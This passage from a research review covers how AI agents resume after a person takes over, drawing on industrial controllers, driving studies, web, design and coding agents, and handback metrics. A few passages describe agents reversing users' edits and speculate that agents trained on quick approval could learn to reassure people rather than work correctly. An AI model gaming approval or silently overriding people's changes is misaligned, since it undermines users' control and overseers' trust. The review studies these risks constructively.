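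Feng and colleagues also propose letting users set rules for when an agent needs approval. These rules would override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. A user could then forbid automatic return of control on payment pages and allow it after captchas. They also recommend that independent evaluators check whether a required control works as expected. To test takeovers, an evaluator could take control halfway through a task, do nothing for ten minutes, and see whether the agent starts again.

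## How can an agent resume without undoing or repeating the person's work?

An agent should resume from the situation as the person left it, not as the agent last recorded it, and it needs to find out whether the person has changed the goal. Industrial controllers can resume exactly where the person left off because they need only a number from the person. A web agent has to work out which of the person's clicks mattered, what they were for and what remains to be done. Several working systems do some of this, but few experiments have tested the individual steps.

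### Bumpless transfer

A controller in a chemical plant might hold a tank at 80 °C by adjusting a steam valve. The target temperature is the setpoint, and the error e is the setpoint minus the measured temperature. A proportional-integral controller opens the valve by

u = K·e + I

where u is the valve opening in per cent, K is a fixed gain and I is the integral, a running total of past errors multiplied by a constant. The first term responds to the present error. The integral keeps growing or shrinking until the error disappears.

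Suppose an operator has taken over from the controller and set the valve to 60%. The tank is 5 degrees too cold, the gain is 2 and the stored integral is 30. If the operator switches back to automatic control, the valve immediately drops to 2 × 5 + 30 = 40%. The controller undoes the operator's work because its integral dates from before the takeover.

The jump can also go the other way. If the integral keeps accumulating at 0.2 per second for each degree of error while the operator is in control, a 5-degree error makes it grow by 1 every second. After a minute it has risen from 30 to 90, and switching back to automatic control opens the valve completely.

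The cure is to keep resetting the integral while the person is in control:

I = manual output − K·e = 60 − 10 = 50

When the operator switches back, the controller calculates 10 + 50 = 60, and the valve stays where it was. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the same formula and describes a smooth return as a basic requirement for every control loop. Some controllers use a feedback loop to pull the integral towards the right value instead of calculating it directly. If that pull is ten times as strong as the normal accumulation, the 5-degree error leaves a bump of half a percentage point.

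The method works only if the controller receives the operator's setting. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* covers the case in which an operator uses a separate hardware station that bypasses the controller. The controller then needs an extra input, the "tieback", for the station's output. Without it, the controller would not receive the 60% and could not calculate the right integral.

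### A smooth return to the wrong goal

In the example, the valve stays at 60% only for a moment. The tank is still 5 degrees below the setpoint, so the integral grows and the valve opens further, reaching 70% after ten seconds if the temperature has not changed. If the operator opened the valve to heat the tank faster, this continues their work. If they had decided that 75 °C was warm enough for this batch, the controller undoes their work despite the smooth transfer, because it matched their output without any information about why they chose it.

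Plants handle this with a second setting that makes the setpoint follow the measured temperature during manual control. When automatic control resumes, the setpoint is 75 °C, the error is zero, the integral is 60 and the valve stays at 60%. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan answers, estimates that 99% of the uses of "bumpless transfer" in his plants include this change of setpoint. He contrasts them with machines that keep a setpoint fixed by a recipe. McMillan answers that the return should always be smooth, but that the choice of setpoint depends on the process and the operators' needs.

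A similar choice arises when a user takes over from a shopping agent and lowers the maximum price from $100 to $80. An agent that sticks to the original instruction may raise the limit back to $100. An agent that treats everything the user leaves behind as the new goal may buy a product that the user opened only for comparison. An engineer can make this choice once, when configuring the controller, but a web agent has to make it at every handback and often can't tell from the page what the user wants.

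### Gradual return in vehicles

Even if the automation resumes smoothly, it may soon move the controls a long way. McMillan notes that a sudden large change can worry operators even when it does no harm, and suggests limiting how fast the output may move. In a car, the driver may also need time to notice that they disagree with the automation and to resist it.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe how authority over steering can shift continuously. The driver and a motor both exert force on the steering wheel, and the wheel's position steers the car. In the simplest version, the motor acts like a spring attached to the angle that the automation has calculated:

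torque = k · (θ_a − θ)

where θ is the wheel's actual angle, θ_a is the automation's angle and k is the stiffness of the spring. With k at zero, the driver steers alone. A very stiff spring amounts to full automation, and any level in between is possible.

Suppose a driver holds the wheel 4 degrees to the left of the automation's angle, and k rises from 0 to 0.5 newton metres per degree over two seconds. The driver feels the pull grow from zero to 2 newton metres over that time, whereas a sudden return would apply it all at once. As it grows, they can let the wheel move if they agree, or hold it if they don't.

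The final stiffness is a compromise, because a stiffer spring gives more help but is harder to overrule when the automation is wrong. Abbink and colleagues argue that the motor should never exceed the force a person can produce, so that the driver can always overrule it. They found ample evidence of short-term benefits, such as lane-following that was at least 30% better in one study, but little evidence about long-term use. These results come from steady assistance and do not show what happens during a handback.

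George, Suryana and colleagues (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026) used a gradual return to automation in a driving simulator. The 24 participants sat in a simulated car that held 50 km/h and steered along a recorded path, overtaking slower vehicles on a two-way road. In one of two modes, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually increased its own until it had full control or the driver steered again.

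In every automated run, the car's recorded path would have taken it into a motorcyclist if the driver had not steered away. The driver's correction did not change that path, so a driver who relaxed their hands while still beside the motorcycle would have felt the wheel begin to turn back towards it. The slow build-up gives the driver time to resist, but the automation would still be undoing the correction.

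The experiment cannot show whether a gradual return to automation is better than a sudden one, because every return in this mode was gradual. A direct comparison still seems to be missing. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. Participants also complained when the wheel resisted their steering, and liked subtle guidance that matched their intentions. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, since all the participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's community.

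Sharing control during a transition may also have drawbacks. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested it in the opposite direction, with 32 drivers taking over from a car that kept half the control for a while. On average, drivers stayed further from a collision than when they got full control at once. But in emergencies the results varied more from person to person, and some drivers crashed while sharing control. A driver returning control usually has more time, so the danger may be smaller, but this too needs testing.

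A web agent can't partly carry out a click, but a designer could return its authority in stages. After a handback, the agent might wait for the user to approve its first step, give the user ten seconds to veto the second, and then go back to its usual five seconds. The user would see early whether the agent had understood the correction, but would have to make one extra decision. This scheme is apparently untested.

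### How CowPilot resumes

In CowPilot, the browser extension from Huq and colleagues, the agent receives a record of what the user did. In slightly simplified form, it chooses its next action by

a_t = π(o_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1})

where o_t is what the agent observes on the page at step t, the other terms are all earlier actions by either party, and π is the language model that makes the choice.

The agent needs both the observation and the history. Suppose a user puts a lamp in the basket and goes back to the product page, which looks the same as before. From the page alone, the agent might conclude that it still has to add the lamp, and add a second one. The user's click in the history shows that this step is done. The history can also be out of date while the page is right, for example if the shop emptied the basket when the session expired.

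The return depends on five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | What the extension does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds, then executes it | The user looks away and misses the chance to object |
| Pause | Stops the agent and starts recording the user | An action already under way takes effect after the pause |
| Capture | Records events on the page, such as clicks, typing and scrolling | The user does something that causes no such event |
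| Translation | Has GPT-4o turn the raw events into the agent's own kinds of action | The model drops a step that mattered or keeps one that didn't |
| Resume | Stops recording and gives the agent the full history | The agent draws the wrong conclusion about why the user acted |

The five-second suggestion is also the user's first protection after a handback. If the agent is about to reverse the correction, the user can see the highlighted button and stop the agent. But people are probably quickest to look away just after fixing something and pressing "resume", when the agent is most likely to have misunderstood them.

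Capture relies on code that runs when the user interacts with part of the page, such as a text field, button or menu. A decision the user makes by reading a page or phoning a colleague is not recorded. The published list of actions also gives no captured event for switching browser tabs, so if a user compares prices in a second tab, the record may show what they chose but not where they looked.

The extension also captures events the agent doesn't need. Moving the mouse across a page can trigger many hover events, most of them meaningless. But some menus open only when the mouse is over them, so the translation has to keep the hover that opened the menu and discard the rest. Likewise, a user who types "Bostn", deletes it and types "Boston" produces several events, but the agent needs only one action, typing "Boston" into the search box. GPT-4o also adds a short description to each action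 to help the agent interpret it.

Even a perfect translation may not show the user's reason. In the filter example from the beginning, the agent sets a location filter too early, and the user clears it and runs the search. The recorded clicks would be the same whether or not the user still wanted the filter. If the task is to find a product in nearby shops, the agent should now set the filter again, because only the timing was wrong. If the user no longer cares about the location, setting it again would undo their work.

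Other corrections are easier to interpret. In one of Huq and colleagues' examples, the agent cannot find a forum about space in a long list. The user opens the forum and presses "resume", and the agent finds the right post and goes to its comments. The user has only completed the step where the agent was stuck, so the original goal is still valid.

Huq and colleagues write that adding the user's actions to the agent's history prevents redundant steps. This is plausible, but they did not test a version without those actions, so the 95% success rate of people and agent together doesn't show how much adding them helped. Researchers could stop the agent at the same point in many tasks, have a person make the same correction each time, and include that correction in the agent's history in only half of the runs. They could then compare how often the agent repeats or undoes the person's work in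 each half.

### When the agent does not see the takeover

The same record can expose private information. CowPilot's typing actions include the typed text, and the system sends the raw events to a language model for translation. If the user types a password while in control, the model would receive it too unless the designer excludes it.

Some systems stop observing at sensitive moments. Feng and colleagues' 2025 review describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent for sites such as financial websites and email. The user has to supervise directly, and the agent stops taking its regular screenshots. This protects the user's data, but the agent doesn't see any changes the user makes during that time, so it has less to compare when it resumes. These products change quickly, so the 2025 description may be out of date.

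Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for a service that runs automated browsers, describes a handoff in which the program needs little information about what a person did. The program sends a request such as "Please log in", and the person opens a live view of the browser, does what the request describes and presses "Done" or "Failed". The program then receives only the result (success, failure or timeout) and a reason if something went wrong, without any password or record of the clicks.

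This is enough for a simple login, but "Done" means only that the person thinks the job is finished. In Cloudflare's first example, the program accepts this answer and goes straight to the next page. In the second, it checks the result itself. GitHub's pages contain a hidden field that stays empty until someone logs in, so the program waits for a username to appear there and then reads it. Reading the name also helps protect against a successful login to the wrong account, which could happen if the person has both a private and a work account.

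The documentation also suggests using the service to have a person approve a shopping cart. Suppose the person lowers the quantity from two to one and presses "Done". The program receives the same answer as if nothing had changed. If it relies on the cart data it read earlier, it may report the wrong total or restore the second item. It should therefore read the cart again, which it can do without having monitored the person's actions.

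A time limit can also cut the person off before they finish. In the first example, the program closes the browser if the person has not finished within ten minutes, so someone still waiting for a security code would lose the session. Cloudflare recommends limits of two to three minutes for quick tasks and 10 to 15 minutes for complex ones, and also allows requests without a limit. Checking whether the person is still active before closing the browser would be safer.

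Designers can also leave out only the sensitive details instead of recording nothing. Gumbo, another system in the review by Feng and colleagues, filters sensitive information out of the user's screen activity before using it. A web agent could similarly record that the user filled in the password field without storing the password, which would preserve the order of the steps. This doesn't help when the visit itself is private, as on a medical website, and a filter can let some sensitive information through.

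An agent can miss some of the user's changes however carefully it checks. After a login, it can confirm the account name and the contents of the basket, but the user may also have changed the default delivery address on a page the agent never visits. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, argue that the interface should show the state the agent has observed and indicate when the agent cannot establish that state. In this example, the agent would report that the login worked and that it has not checked the address. Jin and colleagues built a prototype for background tasks such as playing music but have not tested the idea with users.

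### Edits beside a running agent

People may stop making edits if an agent undoes them. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* describes two studies in which a designer and an agent could change the same canvas at the same time in Figma, a design program. They shared control rather than trading it, since neither had to take over first. But the agent still had to work with changes it had not made, as it would after a handback.

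In the first study, ten professional designers created web pages with an agent that showed each of its steps on the canvas. They could see where it was going wrong and wanted to step in and show it what they meant. However, the agent tracked the canvas as a whole and could not tell their changes from its own. It sometimes reversed or misinterpreted their edits. Designers who had seen this happen avoided editing while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten also attributed their reluctance to earlier experience with other agents.

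The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which tracks who changed what in two ways. One is used when a designer calls Cleo after a pause. Cleo compares the current canvas with the one it left and attributes every difference to the designer, because it was idle in between. An agent is also idle while the person works before an ordinary handback, and a coding agent could do the same by comparing files.

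The comparison is less reliable while Cleo is running. Cleo compares the canvas with what its own actions should have produced and attributes any remaining difference to the designer. If Cleo makes a button 200 pixels wide and later finds it at 240, the designer may have widened it, but Figma's automatic layout may also have stretched it. In the second case, Cleo would preserve a width the designer didn't choose. Cleo can also miss changes, because the canvas description it receives gives full detail only for the top level of elements. A new word inside a nested text box may show up only in the image that Cleo also examines.

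Under its instructions, Cleo must not delete, reverse or override the designer's changes unless the designer asks. It must not redo parts of the plan that the designer has completed, and it keeps its plan unless an edit clearly conflicts with the overall direction. It is also supposed to complete as many items as possible and to prefer doing too much to doing too little. Cleo could therefore fill a section that the designer deliberately left sparse with new elements, without touching any of the existing ones.

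Twelve designers used Cleo in the second study. They worked alongside it in five different ways, during 86 of 255 requests (34%). The researchers proposed the responses in the table after analysing the recordings and interviews.

| What the designer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Edits an element to demonstrate a change | Adopt the change and apply it to similar elements |
| Works on the same part as the agent | Adopt the local change and continue around it |
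| Completes a part that the agent has not reached | Remove that part from the plan and continue with the rest |
| Copies the agent's unfinished work to develop it separately | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original |
| Reuses some of the agent's partial results elsewhere | Preserve those results and continue with its own work |

Designers therefore wanted the agent to adopt edits that showed how something should look, build on parts of the job they had finished, and leave alone any copy they were developing themselves. A rule such as "never touch the user's work" would stop the agent from applying a change elsewhere when the designer meant it as an example.

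The agent may not be able to tell from an edit alone how to respond. If a designer makes one of six buttons green, they may plan to change the other five too, or they may want only that one to be green. A second green button would be good evidence for a pattern. Until then, the agent can leave the others as they are and offer to change them. The original instruction may not help either, because designers sometimes discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent's unfinished work, which gave them a new idea in 4% of the requests.

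People often edited alongside Cleo, which is encouraging, but the comparison with the first agent is weak. The second study used different tasks and gave designers more time, a stop button and the option of adding spoken instructions while the agent worked. Any of these could have made them more willing to step in. The researchers also do not report how often either agent overwrote an edit, so it is unclear how well Cleo follows its rules. It is also unclear whether Cleo can distinguish the five kinds of editing.

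### A handback procedure

These systems suggest five steps for an agent that has just received control. None of the steps has been tested in a controlled study with real users of software agents, although some have more practical support than others.

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Observe again | Reads the current page, file or canvas before acting | Standard in industrial controllers and part of CowPilot and Cleo, but not tested separately in either |
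| State what changed | Lists the changes it found and anything important it could not check | Close to what Jin and colleagues propose; apparently untested |
| Confirm the remaining goal | Asks the person if their changes conflict with the original instruction | Plants decide in advance whether to keep the old setpoint; apparently untested as a question from an agent |
| Protect the person's edits | Leaves them in place unless the person asks for a change | Twelve designers used Cleo with this rule, without a controlled comparison |
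| Act reversibly first | Starts with steps that the person can easily undo | Apparently untested after a handback |

For example, a user might ask an agent to book a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The agent selects a flight with a stopover. The user then takes over, moves the departure from 14 to 15 March, picks a direct flight, enters the passenger's details while the agent is not observing, and presses "resume".

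The agent rereads the page and finds the new date, the new flight and a price of $2,080. It shows the user these three changes and says it has not checked the passenger's details. Because the price now exceeds the original limit, the agent asks whether $2,080 is acceptable. If it did not ask, enforcing the old limit would replace the flight the user had just chosen, and dropping the limit might lead it to add a hotel the user cannot afford.

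If the user accepts the price, the agent keeps the date and flight fixed. It chooses a seat first, because the user can still change that, and pays last. If the seat is wrong, the user may then notice a misunderstanding before any money is spent. The agent should also save the state of the task when the user hands back control, so that it can restore the user's version if something goes wrong. It can restore only what the website allows it to reverse.

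Most handbacks need only part of this procedure. After a person solves a captcha, the agent can check that it has gone from the page and continue without a message or a question. The agent should ask when the person's changes contradict the instruction, or when it could not observe something that affects an irreversible step. Asking every time would slow each handback and give people with only a few steps left another reason to finish the task themselves.

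## How can one tell whether a handback went well?

A handback went well if the agent then does what the person wanted, keeps the person's changes and does not soon need their help again. A high handback rate or a short handback time does not show that any of this happened. Suppose a user takes over a flight booking, switches from a connecting flight to a direct one, and presses "resume" after five seconds. The agent changes the flight back. The user pauses it, picks the direct flight again and presses "resume" again. After four such rounds, the handback rate is 100% and every handback was quick, but the booking still has the connecting flight.

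### Time to re-intervention

Time to re-intervention runs from a handback to the next takeover. Suppose a user does five tasks with each of two agents and takes over twice in every task. The user always hands control back after the first takeover. After the second, the user hands it back in three tasks and finishes the other two alone. Both agents therefore have a handback rate of 8/10 and the same number of takeovers per task. They differ in how many steps they take between the first handback and the second takeover:

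| | Steps in the five tasks | Median | Median time at 13 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 26 seconds |
| Agent B | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 2 minutes 10 seconds |

A user of agent A has to stay at the screen, while a user of agent B can do something else for two minutes.

These medians leave out the three handbacks after which the agent finished the task, just as the Cadillac drivers' median of 49 seconds left out those who never switched the system back on. The cumulative incidence includes them if time is measured from the handback and completion counts as a competing event. Within three steps, agent A's user had to step in again after 5 of 8 handbacks, and agent B's user after none. Within 12 steps, both users had to step in again after 5 of 8.

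The reason for the second takeover matters too. The handback probably failed if the user has to clear the same filter again, but not if they take over to solve a second captcha. Comparing what the user changed each time would separate many failed handbacks from new problems. If the user rejects the agent's first proposal and keeps working, the time to re-intervention is zero steps.

### Work undone and work repeated

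Some bad handbacks lead to no re-intervention because the user notices the damage too late or never. A researcher can find them by saving the page or file at the handback and comparing it with what the agent does next. Two simple measures are

reversal share = the person's changes that the agent undoes without asking / all the person's changes

repetition share = agent steps that redo finished work / all agent steps that change something

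Suppose the user changed the date, chose a new flight and entered the passenger's details. If the agent restores the old date and loses the new flight as a result, the reversal share is 2/3. If it takes five steps that change something, and one of them adds a bag the user had already added, the repetition share is 1/5. Steps that only read the page don't count, because a careful agent should reread it after a handback.

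Both measures weight all changes equally, although restoring the wrong delivery address does more harm than restoring the wrong sort order. A list of what the agent reversed or repeated is therefore more useful than the percentage alone.

In a car, the corresponding measures describe where the car goes and how abruptly. Lane deviation is how much the car's position in the lane varies, usually given as a standard deviation over a fixed period. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

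jerk = change in acceleration / time taken

If sideways acceleration rises from 0 to 0.5 metres per second squared, the jerk is 5 metres per second cubed when the rise takes a tenth of a second, but only 0.5 when it takes a full second. Curves in the road produce both jerk and lane deviation, so researchers need to compare the first seconds after a handback with steady automated driving on the same stretch of road.

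Scoring a handback by the car's distance from the centre of the lane can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a driver moves 40 centimetres to the left to leave room for a lorry and then hands back control. A system that immediately re-centres the car scores well, although it has undone the driver's correction. Measuring how far the car moves from its position at the handback would detect this.

### Success within k actions

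An agent can preserve every change and still fail the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how soon web agents succeed after an interruption. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, appeared in April 2026 and contains 165 web tasks. For each task, a language model wrote a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message that corrected it. The researchers checked the messages by hand. They ran the agent once on the faulty request, replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the correction and let the agent continue.

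The success rate within k actions of the message is

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σ 1[τ ≤ k]

where N is the number of runs, τ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message until it succeeds, and 1[τ ≤ k] is 1 if that number is at most k and 0 otherwise. If four of ten runs succeed, after 3, 5, 9 and 14 actions, then SR(5) is 20%, SR(10) is 30% and SR(30) is 40%.

When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, succeeded about 50% of the time within 10 actions and 55% within 30. If it had not succeeded after 10 actions, it had only about a one in ten chance of succeeding in the next 20, so ten actions after a message would have been a good time for a user to check on it.

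SR(k) also depends on how much work remains. An agent that still needs at least fifteen steps cannot succeed within ten. In InterruptBench, each model received the message at 60% of its own earlier run, so the models did not all continue from the same point. A handback study that compares agents should start them on the same page with the same work left.

One failure shows why acknowledging a change isn't enough. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the website recalculate the route.

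### What the paired comparison measures

Zou and colleagues paired each interrupted run with an uninterrupted run of the same task. The table gives the results for messages that added a detail, with success rates calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Extra output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 138 (8%) |
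| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 671 (22%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 186 (20%) |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 89 (3%) |

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model produces, so their number shows how much the model wrote, including its reasoning. The number of actions changed by less than one on average, so most of the extra tokens were in the text the models wrote between actions.

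In the uninterrupted runs, the agent never received the missing detail, but the researchers still scored its work against the complete request. The rise from 13% to 55% therefore shows how much the detail helped, but not how the interruption itself affected performance. To measure the effect of receiving the detail late, the researchers would have to give another agent the complete request at the start.

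Tasks that failed with or without the message account for 93% of Haiku's extra tokens and 90% of Sonnet's. When the message corrected a mistake instead of adding a detail, Opus used 785 fewer tokens per run than without it, probably because it stopped pursuing the wrong goal. Token use after a handback is therefore easier to interpret if successful and failed tasks are reported separately.

The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and in 57% when it came 80% of the way through. They conclude that smaller models cope worse with late messages, but part of the evidence looks like a copying error, because Haiku's results match DeepSeek's to the last digit on all five websites at three of the four positions. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 30% to 24%, a difference of ten tasks.

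*AGIBenchmark* (November 2026) has a fairer design. Its agents work on the same final problem with and without a correction along the way, so the difference in success reflects how much the correction lowers it. In a third condition, an operation changes something, but its reply does not show whether it took effect. An agent can face the same uncertainty after a handback if the user pressed "pay" just before returning control and the page has not yet confirmed the payment.

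InterruptBench tested only models from 2025. Its user never took over from the agent, and only sent messages telling it what had changed. After a real handback, the agent often has to work out what changed from the page or the record of the user's clicks.

### When the user changes the code

In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a test closer to a handback, in which a simulated user edits the files. Nine models attempted 200 programming repairs from a standard benchmark. Whenever an agent reached a critical part of the code, the simulated user, up to three times per task, tried to change that part and sent a message about the change. The edits averaged seven lines and looked plausible but were deliberately wrong, and even the correct repair failed the tests when combined with them.

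The researchers also tried the message and the edit separately, and an edit that helped with the task without completing it.

| What the simulated user did | Models | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Made a wrong edit and sent a message | 9 | −7.7 points on average, from −1.3 to −16.5 |
| Made a wrong edit silently | 4 | −1.0 to −9.5 points |
| Only sent a message | 4 | −2.0 to +3.0 points |
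| Made a helpful edit | 7 | −0.1 points on average |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary handbacks, because people usually step in to help. The agents did worse when they had to recognise that an edit conflicted with the task. Finding someone else's changes in the code did not in itself disrupt them.

The two strongest models coped best. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, they lost 10 and 8 points. That set had only 25 tasks, which each model attempted twice, so these losses amount to five and four runs. Newer models have since replaced both and may not show the same result.

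These results make the reversal share harder to interpret. In a sample of runs, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit 90% of the time and Opus 80% of the time, so a measure that treats every reversal as a fault would rank both models near the bottom. But among the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, 63% ended with the wrong code still in place, and an agent that always protects the user's work would fail in the same way.

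A better measure would count reversals that the agent did not announce and reversals that the person later undid. If an agent says, "Your change makes this test fail, so I propose to remove it", the user can object. Real users probably make fewer wrong edits than this simulated user, but they do make some, and an agent that explains the conflict is more useful than one that silently obeys or overrules them.

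A program chose when the simulated user made edits, and that user never worked through a stretch of the task before handing it back. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible simulated user, which can, for instance, replace a source table after seeing the agent's first analysis. They used it to train agents in almost 65,000 synthetic work environments, and average scores on six general benchmarks rose by 4 to 9 points. These scores do not separately measure how well an agent continues after such an edit, but researchers could use the same simulated user to test that.

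### Resuming without keeping track

For voice agents, resuming and resuming correctly are separate abilities. *Joi-Bench-Task* (November 2026) tested five agents that were instructed to continue reporting the results of a task after a user interrupted them. They did so in 74% of cases after a pause, but in only 49% after a question from the user. Gemini resumed in 90% of cases after a pause, yet had an omission rate of 43% for information it should have passed on.

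Part of the difficulty is knowing where the interruption happened. A voice agent may have sent ten seconds of audio to the user's device when only four have played. If the agent resumes from the end of what it sent, the user misses six seconds. A web agent makes a similar mistake if it treats a click as done because it sent the command, even though the user paused the agent before the page responded.

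Other researchers also separate the two abilities. *IHBench* (2026) gives voice agents one score for completing the task and another for the quality of their recovery. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends stating what the disruption was, which state the agent had to restore and how the researchers checked it. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), a navigating agent has to resume its first task from wherever a second task leaves it. However, the agent carried out the second task itself, so it has a record of everything that happened.

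### Does the person know who is in control?

People's experience of a handback matters as well as its result. Researchers usually measure that experience with questionnaires about control and workload. The NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, asks about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

Low workload after a handback may mean that the agent is working well or that the user has stopped checking it. User ratings such as PlowPilot's also don't show what people did after returning control, so questionnaires are most informative when paired with an action log. A user who reports low workload is in a much better position if they also catch the agent's mistakes.

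A more basic question is whether people know who is acting. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, studied this with 24 participants in November 2026. Each participant interviewed four virtual figures, using the same five questions. Before each interview, an experimenter correctly said whether a person or a computer controlled the figure. In two of the four interviews, control switched after the second answer, once from person to computer and once from computer to person. Participants did not know that control could switch.

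After each interview, participants rated how far the figure had seemed human-controlled or computer-controlled. Their ratings reflected whether a human or a computer had control at the start, and the researchers found no evidence that people changed their minds after a switch. Participants then learned that control might have changed. They watched recordings of their interviews and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control, but their average ratings still did not change significantly after either switch.

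People liked a figure more when a human controlled the later part of the interview, although they did not identify the controller as human. Someone may therefore notice that an interaction has become smoother or more awkward without concluding that control has changed.

Participants judged who controlled another figure and never had control to give back, so the study doesn't show that users forget pressing "resume". The "computer" played recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the figure live, speaking from the same scripts, so the two were hard to tell apart. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a small shift in beliefs, and the ratings did move slightly in the expected direction. The finding is most relevant when control returns automatically, because no action by the user marks the change. Designers of such systems should not expect people to infer a switch from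 behaviour alone.

Researchers could test a handback to a web or driving agent directly by pausing the task at random moments and asking the user, "Who will take the next action?" They could then check the answers against the log. A user who thinks the agent has resumed when it is waiting loses time, while one who thinks it is waiting when it is about to make a payment may lose money.

The questions can make people more alert. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated ratings can also interrupt the experience and reveal what a study is about. Asking each person only once or twice, at moments that vary from person to person, would reduce these problems but require more participants.

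### Does the person keep supervising?

A long time to re-intervention may mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is checking it. Suppose one agent makes an error in 4% of its steps and its user catches 75% of them. Another makes an error in 10% of its steps and its user catches 30%. Both users step in at 3% of steps, or about once every 33 steps. But errors go uncaught in 1% of the first agent's steps and 7% of the second's.

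To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to know what share of errors the user catches, which can be estimated by planting known errors in the agent's work. If the user finds 6 of 20, the estimated share is 30%, and dividing the 3% by 0.3 gives an estimated true error rate of 10%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the researcher has to remove any the user misses before they do harm.

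*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), recommends planted errors as one way to detect weakening supervision. It argues that current agents wear away the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them, and repeated approval requests teach people to approve without much thought. People who no longer do the task themselves gradually lose the skill to recognise errors. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

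Training could make this worse. If a developer treats quick approval as a sign of good work, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Similarly, an agent trained to get control back often and fast might learn to reassure people instead of resuming correctly. The handback rate is therefore a risky training target, even where it is useful for describing handbacks.

The evidence for the whole chain is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking long-term use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and research in which people preferred models that agreed with them. Most of this research is about using AI to write, make decisions or get advice. It makes the argument plausible, but it does not measure how people's supervision of an agent changes over months.

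For agents, part of the evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These are weaknesses, since code can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. But interviews at one time cannot show that the developers used to check more carefully. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company.

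However, the developers interviewed set limits before the agent started and worked out plans with it, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result. Someone who spends ten minutes restricting what an agent may do can reasonably spend less time watching it. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect supervision. A drop in review time alone would not distinguish efficient supervision from neglect.

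Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment, but it doesn't show that people will fail to make it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, and propose reviewing related actions together and requiring explicit checks before consequential ones. They add that no interface can fully make up for a supervisor's tiredness or lack of necessary expertise.

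Interruptions were more common among experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent and stayed stable among the developers studied by Baumann and colleagues, so field data do not show a simple decline in supervision. But these findings don't measure how many errors people missed, so supervision could still have weakened.

Other figures from the same developers are more worrying. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, they kept 65% of the lines it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Code from the first group of sessions also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as jointly written code. That makes it hard to explain the higher share by better code alone, although the two groups of sessions may have involved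 different kinds of project.

None of this research tracks how well people supervise from one handback to the next. A takeover might improve supervision, because the person has just looked closely at the task and practised doing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to maintain skills. But a takeover could also weaken supervision if the person thinks the problem is fixed and looks away, as the Iowa drivers did after handing back control. An experiment could plant one error before a takeover and a similar one at different times after the handback, then compare how many people catch each.

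Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people review faster while approving just as often, or stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge workers. People who know that someone is timing them may also leave a page open longer without reading it.

### What incident reports can add

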